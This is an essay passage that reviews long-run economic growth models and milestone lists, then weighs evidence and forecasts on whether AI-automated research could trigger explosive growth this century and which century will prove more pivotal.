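Another omission is natural resources. Roodman added them to a simulated economy, where production uses them up and sunlight slowly replenishes them. The extra resources made the take-off come about 1,000 years earlier. Then the booming economy exhausted them, and output fell almost to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people in the simulation can't change their behaviour when they see trouble coming. But the simulation shows that a model can match the long acceleration of the past and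 still end in collapse.

He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. When growth depends on size, a modest gain or loss can build on itself until the economy is on a very different path. In one set of simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE.

This conclusion is easier to defend than the date of 2047, although it relies on the same doubtful ancient data and assumes that the old feedback still operates. A forecast of steady 2% or 3% growth until 2200 also relies on an assumption, that whatever has kept growth steady since the 19th century will continue to do so for nearly two more centuries.

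## Long-run growth as a series of stages

Robin Hanson treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the main events in the history of growth, rather than as small variations in the one long acceleration of a hyperbolic curve. In his model, the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then switches to a rate more than a hundred times higher. He calls each period of steady growth a growth mode and asks what would happen if the economy switched again.

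### Three modes in two million years

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses a history of world output that the economist Brad De Long built mostly from population estimates. For the earliest period, Hanson substituted newer estimates from genetics, which suggest that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. The series has 54 data points.

His simplest model adds up several quantities that each grow exponentially. Suppose a village earns 1,000 coins a year from farming, which doubles every 1,000 years, and one coin a year from industry, which doubles every ten years. After 50 years, industry still brings in only 3% of the village's income. After 100 years it brings in about half, and after 150 about 97%, so total income now doubles nearly every ten years. Industry grew at the same rate throughout, but at first it was too small to noticeably affect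 the total.

Hanson prefers a version that lets the takeover be fast or slow:

output = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher a makes the switch more sudden, and an a near 0 makes it very gradual. Economists call this form CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. The best fit has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output it added |
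|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The odd-looking date for industry follows from the fitted values of a, which are 2.4 for the switch to farming and only 0.094 for the switch to industry. These values mean the world was just halfway through the industrial revolution in 2020. Hanson suggests that the values differ because farming and hunting competed for the same land and workers, whereas better farming freed workers for industry. Being halfway through would also explain why the economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, rather than every 6.3.

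With such a low *a*, though, the industrial mode is hardly a stage. The fitted values give a slow acceleration over four centuries, with growth of about 1% a year in 1800, 5% in 2000, 8% in 2100 and 10% only in about 2200.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry in about 2060. Hanson concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates. The test also slightly favors the model, because he chose its form knowing how the 20th century had turned out.

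The years since he wrote are a fairer test of the model, and it has not done well. Output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the CES fit implies that it should have grown about 2.7-fold and the plain sum implies about 2.4-fold.

### A mode that doubles in weeks

To project the next mode, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. In economic history, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. He takes a third speed-up from animal evolution. The largest animal brain doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, so hunting grew about 150 times as fast as brains had.

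If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The plain sum gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years, because it needs a fourth term with a 58-year doubling time to describe the industrial revolution. Hanson found that term hard to interpret and suspected it only smoothed the transition.

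The precision is an illusion, since it comes from three numbers that happen to be close together, one of which doesn't measure economic output. If we drop that number and assume that speed-ups vary randomly around a typical factor (with their logarithms following a bell curve), the other two give a standard 95% range for the next doubling time that runs from about seven years, which would be no speed-up, to about an hour and a half. Two transitions are evidence that large jumps in growth are possible, but they give us almost no information about the size of the next one.

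Hanson (2000) was more careful in the paper's December revision, writing that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. Karnofsky also concedes, in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, that he sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any regular pattern, but he considers Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess if they do.

### The dates

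Hanson gets his dates in three ways, each time asking when the industrial mode will have added as much growth as some earlier mode did. The last column gives the date if industry lasts for about 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did.

| Method | Dates from other modes | Date from animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, counting doublings of output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, counting doublings of output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
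| CES, counting doublings of the dominant mode alone | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. Five of the others fall in the 21st century and two in the 22nd. The dates are different ways of handling the same few facts, so these counts can't be read as odds. Both 22nd-century dates also depend on the number of times brains doubled in size over 550 million years, and it is hard to see why that would help predict how long an industrial economy will last. Without those two dates, the model points to this century, but only if industry lasts for about as many doublings as farming or hunting did. By one of Hanson's counts, it has already lasted for more doublings than either.

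Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a different model, based on saving, to estimate that growth could become extremely fast around 2150. Investors want a higher return when they expect to be richer later, and Hanson put the return they require at 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. He divided the growth rate of the whole economy by that return to get a savings fraction, which was 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. In the model, people's impatience holds growth down until this fraction gets close to 100%. A straight line through the figures reaches 100% near 2150. Hanson doubted that a single new technology could bring the date much closer, because it would have to raise the return on almost every kind of investment.

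Nick Bostrom objected in a published commentary that the line rested on only three data points, apart from a figure for 1750 that Hanson himself called very crude. Hanson did not dispute this, and said he didn't expect better data to keep supporting a straight line. Data from 2000 to 2019 have so far given it little support, since his formula yields about 67% for those years, no higher than in 1995.

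By then he had moved on to growth modes. In a mailing-list message of 5 June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that the economy might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. That same month, then, he published one extrapolation pointing to the middle of the 21st century and another pointing to the middle of the 22nd. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later restatement on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that "within a century or so" the economy would change, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster. A commenter complained that this is not much of a prediction, since most readers will be dead before anyone can check it.

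### The next mode need not be the last

Hanson sketched how the economy might switch to doubling every 2.3 weeks. In his example, the switch first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by about a sixteenth, say from 4% to 4.25%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Earlier modes lasted roughly eight or nine doublings. If the next one doubles output every two weeks and also lasts nine doublings, it will end after 18 weeks. A mode 150 times faster would double output about every two hours and last less than a day, and the one after that would last about eight minutes. However many modes followed in this pattern, together they would last only a little more than 18 weeks. As Roodman points out, an endless series of revolutions would reach infinity in a finite time, as his own curve does, even though each mode is an ordinary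 exponential.

Nobody expects the cascade to go that far, and each switch would take some time. But the example shows that the next economic transition could be followed by others within the same century. So even someone who expects several more revolutions can't conclude that any of them will happen in the 22nd century.

Slower growth modes would spread the transitions out. Suppose the next mode begins in 2066 and doubles output every four years. These are the latest date and the slowest rate that the plain sum gives when brains are not used to estimate the date. Nine doublings would then take 36 years, and the following transition would come in 2102. The 21st and 22nd centuries would each have one transition, and neither transition would have to be final.

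### Why fast growth must be brief

Physical limits on growth are a better reason than Hanson's pattern to think that we live in unusual times. MacAskill, who credits the argument to Hanson, calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce about 10<sup>19</sup> times today's entire output for every atom in the galaxy. Total output would grow by a factor of 1.02<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>86</sup>, so his figure implies about 10<sup>67</sup> atoms. Even with Karnofsky's higher limit of 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, output per atom would be about 10<sup>16</sup> times today's entire output.

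The table shows how long various rates of growth would take to multiply output by 10<sup>70</sup>, or roughly one of today's world economies per atom.

| Growth | Time to reach 10<sup>70</sup> times today's output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 161,000 years |
| 2% a year | 8,100 years |
| 3.5% a year | 4,700 years |
| 30% a year | 610 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 9 years |

The real limits are tighter, because an economy can use only the atoms it can reach. In nine years, even a spaceship travelling at the speed of light would pass only a handful of stars, so an economy that doubled every two weeks would have to slow down well before the nine years were up. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years would last only 40 years if it went through 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any economic mode has gone through so far. Hanson thinks such a mode would bring the economy to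 fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

Growth at anything like today's rate must therefore be a brief phase. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, at most 80 or so of those ten million centuries can have 2% growth. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time. He adds that fast growth might matter because, if the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, they are more likely to come upon one while they are inventing things quickly.

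MacAskill grants that none of this singles out the 21st century. The 22nd and most other centuries before the year 10,000 are just as likely to be among the 80. His argument about critical inventions supports whichever century has the fastest progress. That would be the 21st if a new growth mode began in 2060 and soon ran into physical limits, and the 22nd if it began in 2120.

### Lists of turning points

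Some writers look for acceleration in the dates of major events instead of in output. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, noticed that the interval between major turning points seems to halve each time. He measured backwards from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, bows and arrows appeared at 256, agriculture at 128, writing and the first high civilizations at 64, and Greek democracy and philosophy at 32. The list continues through printing in China, the Renaissance, the steam engine and electricity to the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He allows an error of about 10% in each date. If the halving continues, infinitely many turning points will occur before 2040.

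Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on AI for decades, was the first to suggest that his readers shouldn't trust the list. He was born in 1963 and admitted that he would very much like to see the end of the series. He also imagined a historian in 1525 making a similar list. Printing had come to Europe in about 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, to 12 years, then 6, then 3, the series would converge in about 1540.

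He suspects that people give about the same amount of memory to the last 20 years as to the 20 before that, the 40 before those, the 80 before those, and so on. This would produce the pattern even if important events had always come at a constant rate. Suppose one important event happens every year, and the chance that a historian still lists it is one divided by its age in years. The list will contain about as many events from between 10 and 20 years ago as from between 10,000 and 20,000 years ago. Events will therefore seem to come faster towards the present, whenever the historian lives.

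Similar lists can lead to the opposite forecast. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) combines lists from several sources, including ChatGPT, Carl Sagan and a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He groups 128 events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to the emergence of AI in 2023. He assumes that all 14 are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the shorter the gap after a milestone, the more complexity it must have added.

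Modis then fits a bell-shaped curve to the results and finds that we are near its peak. After the peak, milestones come further and further apart. He expects the next in about 2050, another between 2085 and 2092, and the one after that between 2142 and 2163. The rest of this century would therefore have two milestones and the 22nd century would have one.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Modis says that the milestones before the Renaissance follow a plain exponential, so only the last handful can show signs of a peak, and a bell curve must fall after its peak, whatever actually happens. His method also put the most recent milestone, the arrival of AI, in about 2033, which was a decade too late.

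He has considered the objection about memory. Somebody once told him that he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of it, or even of the internet. He answers that people don't forget the very greatest events, and that his forecasts rest mainly on events since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten. This doesn't address the tendency to overrate the present. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 hadn't forgotten anything important, but he still went wrong because he lived so close to the Reformation. Asking ChatGPT for a list of events is unlikely to help, since it was trained mostly on the writing of people alive now.

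This is less of a problem with figures for economic output. Deciding which changes count as growth modes still takes judgment, but we can see that the economy grew faster in 1950 than in 1750 without relying on a list of great events.

### Stages or a smooth curve

The two models of growth have much in common, although their supporters disagree. In Hanson's fit, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled another 7.6 times during the farming era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. In the hyperbolic equation, both cases correspond to a B of about 0.9. Hanson's stages therefore follow a hyperbola in discrete steps, and this hyperbola is steeper than Roodman's, whose estimate of B is 0.55.

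Accounts of long-run growth differ on whether it really happened in distinct steps. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argued that growth seems to have had quite different causes in different eras. Among hunters it may have come mainly from human evolution. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and built up herds, while industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. He also pointed to modern countries that barely grew for decades and then surged when an obstacle such as bad government went away. The whole world may have been held back in a similar way before 1700.

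Paul Christiano accepted this for farming. If people's food is the sum of what they find and what they grow, growth will jump when what they grow overtakes what they find. But he thought the industrial revolution had too many explanations for the same argument to apply. If seven separate things made the difference and changed at different times, growth would look smooth. Garfinkel replied that historians think most of them did change within the same few centuries, and that one can believe this without knowing why. The economic historian Robert Allen links several of them. In his account, trade made England rich and its wages high, high wages made it worth inventing machines to replace workers, and cheap coal made the machines worth running.

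Roodman found the idea of episodes quite plausible, partly because his own smooth model fit the industrial revolution poorly. But he knew of no simple theory that would produce episodes as "more people, more ideas" produces a hyperbola. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes have already happened, which neither model allows for.

Archaeology might in principle help show whether growth came in stages or followed a smooth curve. Hanson argues in an Overcoming Bias post that his model predicts a gradual speed-up between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that seem to fit, such as a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. But a smooth curve also predicts gradual change. Hanson's post and paper also differ on the switch to farming, which is about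 as smooth as the switch to industry in the post but far more sudden in the paper.

Stages seem to describe past growth slightly better than a smooth curve does, mostly because of the industrial revolution, but the smooth curve has the better theory behind it. The choice between them makes little difference to the question of which century matters more, because both models allow for a huge acceleration and neither can be used to date it to within a century. Karnofsky says his case for this century would be somewhat weaker if history were a series of stages, but that most of it would still hold, because either pattern contradicts the assumption that growth has always been steady.

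Christiano suggested a looser rule that fits both, in which accelerations happen more or less at random and the wait for the next one tends to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. World output last took about 19 years to double, so a multiple of three would put the next acceleration in the early 2080s, and a multiple of five would put it in the early 2120s. He added that decades of slowing growth make stagnation more likely than the rule alone would suggest. He summarized what history implies about another take-off as "maybe, maybe not", and concluded that one has to look at what is actually happening in technology.

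## Whether AI will bring the next transition this century

Most people who expect another acceleration this century think AI will cause it. They usually make three claims: AI is improving quickly, this will make the world economy grow explosively (by 30% a year or more), and the change will be final. A person can accept one and reject the others. AI might become brilliant at mathematics and programming while the economy keeps growing at 3% a year. Explosive growth might last for a decade and still leave values and institutions open to change. Nearly all the recent evidence is about how fast AI is improving.

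### How AI could close the loop

Falling birth rates broke the old feedback loop between output and ideas. AI that can do research would restore it, because a society can use extra output to build more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a faster loop that could run inside AI companies. AI systems that are good at AI research add to a company's research workforce, which then builds better systems that add to it again. Better software also needs less computing power, so a company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has.

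Many technologies help to improve themselves without setting off runaway progress. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, for example. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

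They start from a standard model of research, which says (leaving out a constant) that

growth rate of A = R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress then keeps speeding up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

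If λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before. The tenth takes two and a half months, and modelled efficiency becomes infinite after a little more than six years. If we swap λ and β, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes nearly five years. AI does all the research in both cases, so even complete automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

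### Davidson's report of 2021

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report in 2021 on whether economic growth could become explosive by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, meaning AI that would make world output grow by 20% to 30% a year. Davidson wanted to know whether economists had good reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, because if they did, Cotra's estimates had to be wrong.

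Davidson concluded that they didn't. Models in which growth stays constant forever usually need some quantity to have one exact value. If it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades away. He put about 75% probability on theories like Charles Jones's, in which steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. Those theories predict that economic growth will slow as population growth slows if people continue to do the research, but will probably explode if AI can replace them.

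Davidson also argued that growth could explode without many new ideas. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, twice as many machines can produce twice as much. Suppose machines produce goods each year worth half their own cost, and society spends 60% of that output on building more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy then grows by 30% a year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek also expect dramatic effects if machines can copy themselves, even without automated research.

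Expert opinion was against Davidson. In the best survey he could find, experts forecast on average that output per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every expert was at least 90% sure that growth would stay below 5%. Davidson replied that the survey included growth figures only for the 20th century and no questions about AI or explosive growth. He thought explosive growth this century was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was also highly plausible.

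One objection he considered was that no part of the economy was growing explosively. That is no longer true. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But sales of new products often grow this quickly at first, so the figures are weak evidence about how the whole economy will grow.

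### Several loops at once

Davidson has since worked out the theory more fully with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper models an economy with several fields of research, in which progress in one field makes the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

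Loops too weak to cause an explosion separately can therefore cause one together. Suppose self-sustaining acceleration needs a total strength of 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops add 0.5, growth accelerates. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite output within six years. Like Roodman's, this infinity isn't literal, but the simulation shows that a small amount of automation in other sectors can determine whether growth explodes.

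Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own: about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for building more chips. These are informal judgments that assume AI has already automated AI research. Building more chips is the most likely loop to work but also the slowest, because chip factories take years to build.

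### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the software loop is already strong enough. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In past models, software had to become about 15% more efficient to gain one point on this index. Research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, so they assumed that 15% more effort makes software about 15% more efficient. So if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, each improvement leads to another at least as large.

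They then looked at Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

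The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and speeding up an engineer's tasks doesn't speed up research by as much. But they also expect that the gain per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a shorter note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

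### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Suppose a project takes ten months and AI can do nine months of the work instantly. The remaining work still takes a month, so the project goes only ten times as fast, however capable the AI is. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links, and argue that they would hold back an explosion in growth. For example, if an industry accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes its products free, the economy can produce only about 2% more, unless people find ways to use those products in place of other things.

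AI research has weak links too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A million AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to find out how easily thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

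Other limits could cut an acceleration short. If training a model has two equally expensive stages, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. AI may also invent methods that work well only with far more computing power than anyone has, since much of the past progress in software has helped mainly the largest models.

Money also limits AI progress. If spending on AI research began at 0.1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output in less than seven years. Growth in computing power must slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. This is a reason to doubt that progress will continue at its recent pace until AI can do everything.

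The best reply to Jones and Tonetti is that the list of tasks AI can't do keeps getting shorter. If AI has already made a project go ten times as fast, and then learns to do nine tenths of the work still left to people, the project goes a hundred times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model as long as automation advances quickly enough.

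Even if weak links meant that AI could never raise output more than tenfold, growth could still be fast. The economy would grow by 26% a year if that gain took ten years, but by less than 5% a year if it took 50. The argument from weak links is therefore mostly about how long automation will take. It seems much stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research, where a few companies control most of the steps and have strong reasons to remove bottlenecks.

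### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came a generation later, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors. On this view, AI's effect on the economy depends less on what it can do in a laboratory than on how quickly organisations learn to use it and how much risk they are willing to take.

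The evidence from businesses so far fits this view well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, whereas explosive growth would more than double output in that time.

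One good reply is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for anyone else, and they do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months. And if AI eventually learns a job as a new employee does, firms won't need to reorganise before they benefit. But so far only the AI companies' own use is well documented, so the reply supports rapid AI progress much better than explosive growth.

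*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how history works. Those who expect a transformation tend to believe that technical change always accelerates, and Fisher and Severini think this group carries a heavy burden of proof. The belief predates computers. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal production was doubling to predict that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

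Adams shows the danger of relying on a trend alone. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil answers the usual objection that every trend levels off. He accepts that each technology does, but argues that another takes over, and that overall progress continues because each new technology builds on the last. Nobody can settle that kind of disagreement by studying chips. But people can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and they have begun to do so since Fisher and Severini wrote.

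### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring at least a century's worth of technical progress in ten years. MacAskill explained the idea to 80,000 Hours by imagining that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. At that pace, the atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, said that with 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days, the government would probably have acted much more aggressively.

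The comparison is meant to be unsettling because human thinking would not speed up. Many other things would not speed up either. A perfect trial of how childhood diet affects life expectancy would still take about 70 years. New drugs would still need human trials and approval, and physicists would still need years to build something like the Large Hadron Collider. MacAskill expects companies to hand decisions to AI fairly quickly and governments to do so much more slowly, partly because of privacy and purchasing rules and partly because voters may not accept it.

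Mathematics and computer science could move fastest, since researchers can make progress in them at their desks. MacAskill would add the parts of biology, materials science and social science that rely on simulations or existing data. The decade's inventions would therefore differ from those of an ordinary century. It might bring hundreds of years of progress in mathematics without settling what people should eat.

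The claim is also less extreme than it sounds when expressed as economic growth. A century of 2% growth makes people about seven times as rich. The same gain in ten years would require growth of 22% a year, which is still below the usual threshold for explosive growth, and output would probably grow more slowly than technology improves. MacAskill thinks progress might be much faster, perhaps 1,000 years' worth in a decade. He would prefer the economy to grow by about 10% a year and recommends slowing down an intelligence explosion.

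### What has happened so far

The best evidence on the research loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

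According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers still run Anthropic's AI development and mostly use AI as an assistant. Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with the earlier Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Taken at face value, this doubling passes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point if the newer model scores less than five points higher. But the reports come from interviews and informal polls, and people are bad at judging how much a tool helps them.

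Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about some points.

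METR's finding is strong evidence that AI progress has sped up at one leading company, but it doesn't yet show that the loop can sustain itself. A better tool can double a company's pace once and then leave it steady at the new level, and AI companies were also adding chips and staff throughout this period. Evidence for a self-sustaining loop would require the pace to keep rising even when the companies stop adding chips and staff.

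AI has also begun to solve famous problems in mathematics. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and carries a million-dollar prize, along with the Jacobian conjecture and several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that these results, together with AI-designed viruses and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, were convincing evidence that the singularity had begun, by which he meant a period in which AI makes science as a whole move too fast for people to keep up. The mathematical results are real, but Clark has an interest in people believing his conclusion, because he co-founded Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

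Mathematics may be a poor guide to everything else, though. An AI system can try a proof, find out whether it works and try again, which nobody can do with a foreign policy or a new kind of school. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a human can. Sanderson answered that it would just be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

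Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and improving its own software while improving much more slowly at most other work. The economic evidence so far is consistent with this. AI's measured contribution to output is small compared with its performance on tests, and there is no sign yet of explosive growth. An explosion could still come later, since the strongest models are very new and adoption takes time, but anyone who predicts one is relying on theory and trends in AI rather than on economic data.

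### Forecasts

Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters whether progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Those odds now look low, though the measures are not the same.

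Forecasts for the next few years have become bold. Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in a November video essay that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He also predicted that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes*, projects that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

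Others expect a slower process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that this will cause a sudden take-off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. In a debate that Patel published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

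Politics could also delay the transition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and President Trump opposed. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year.

These forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, but they bear on whether the transition begins this century. Even Erdil, one of the more cautious people in this debate, has a median date 60 years before 2100. Patel could be right about 2030, though, and weak links and slow adoption could still keep growth below 30% a year for decades. The forecasts also don't cover whether people in 2150 will still be able to change what the AI of the 2030s or 2040s brings about.

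## The 21st and 22nd centuries compared

Whether the 22nd century will matter more than the 21st depends mostly on whether a final transition comes before 2101. If one does, people in the 22nd century will have little left to decide. Otherwise, they will probably know more than we do and may face larger decisions. Advanced AI makes an early final transition more likely, but it could transform the world in the 2040s and still leave the biggest choices to people born a century later.

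### Four possible histories

The table compares four ways the next two centuries could go. Extinction counts as a final transition.

| What happens | More pivotal century | More influential century |
|---|---|---|
| A final transition comes before 2101 | 21st | 21st, if people can tell which actions would help |
| A large transition comes before 2101 and a larger one comes later | 22nd, if the larger one comes by 2200 | Unclear, but probably the 22nd |
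| The first large or final transition comes in the 22nd century | 22nd | Probably the 22nd |
| Neither century has a large transition | Close to a tie | Probably the 22nd, by a little |

Suppose AI-run institutions become permanent in 2060. A person in 2126 might understand ethics far better than anyone today but have no way to act on that understanding. The 21st century would then be more influential even if people now understand AI badly, as long as their efforts do more good than harm on average. Nearly all of that influence would come before 2060, because people in 2090 would be as powerless as people in 2126.

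If AI replaces most human work in 2045 but settles little else, and the main powers agree in 2130 on a permanent division of the galaxy, the 22nd century is clearly more pivotal than the 21st. If that agreement comes in 2700 instead, the 21st century is probably more pivotal than the 22nd, although neither is the hinge of history.

It is harder to say which century is more influential in this case. People in the 2120s would be closer to the decision and would know more about it. But if the world economy had grown 1,000-fold by then, the same amount of resources would be a thousandth of the share of the economy it is today. That would matter a lot if influence over the agreement depended on relative wealth.

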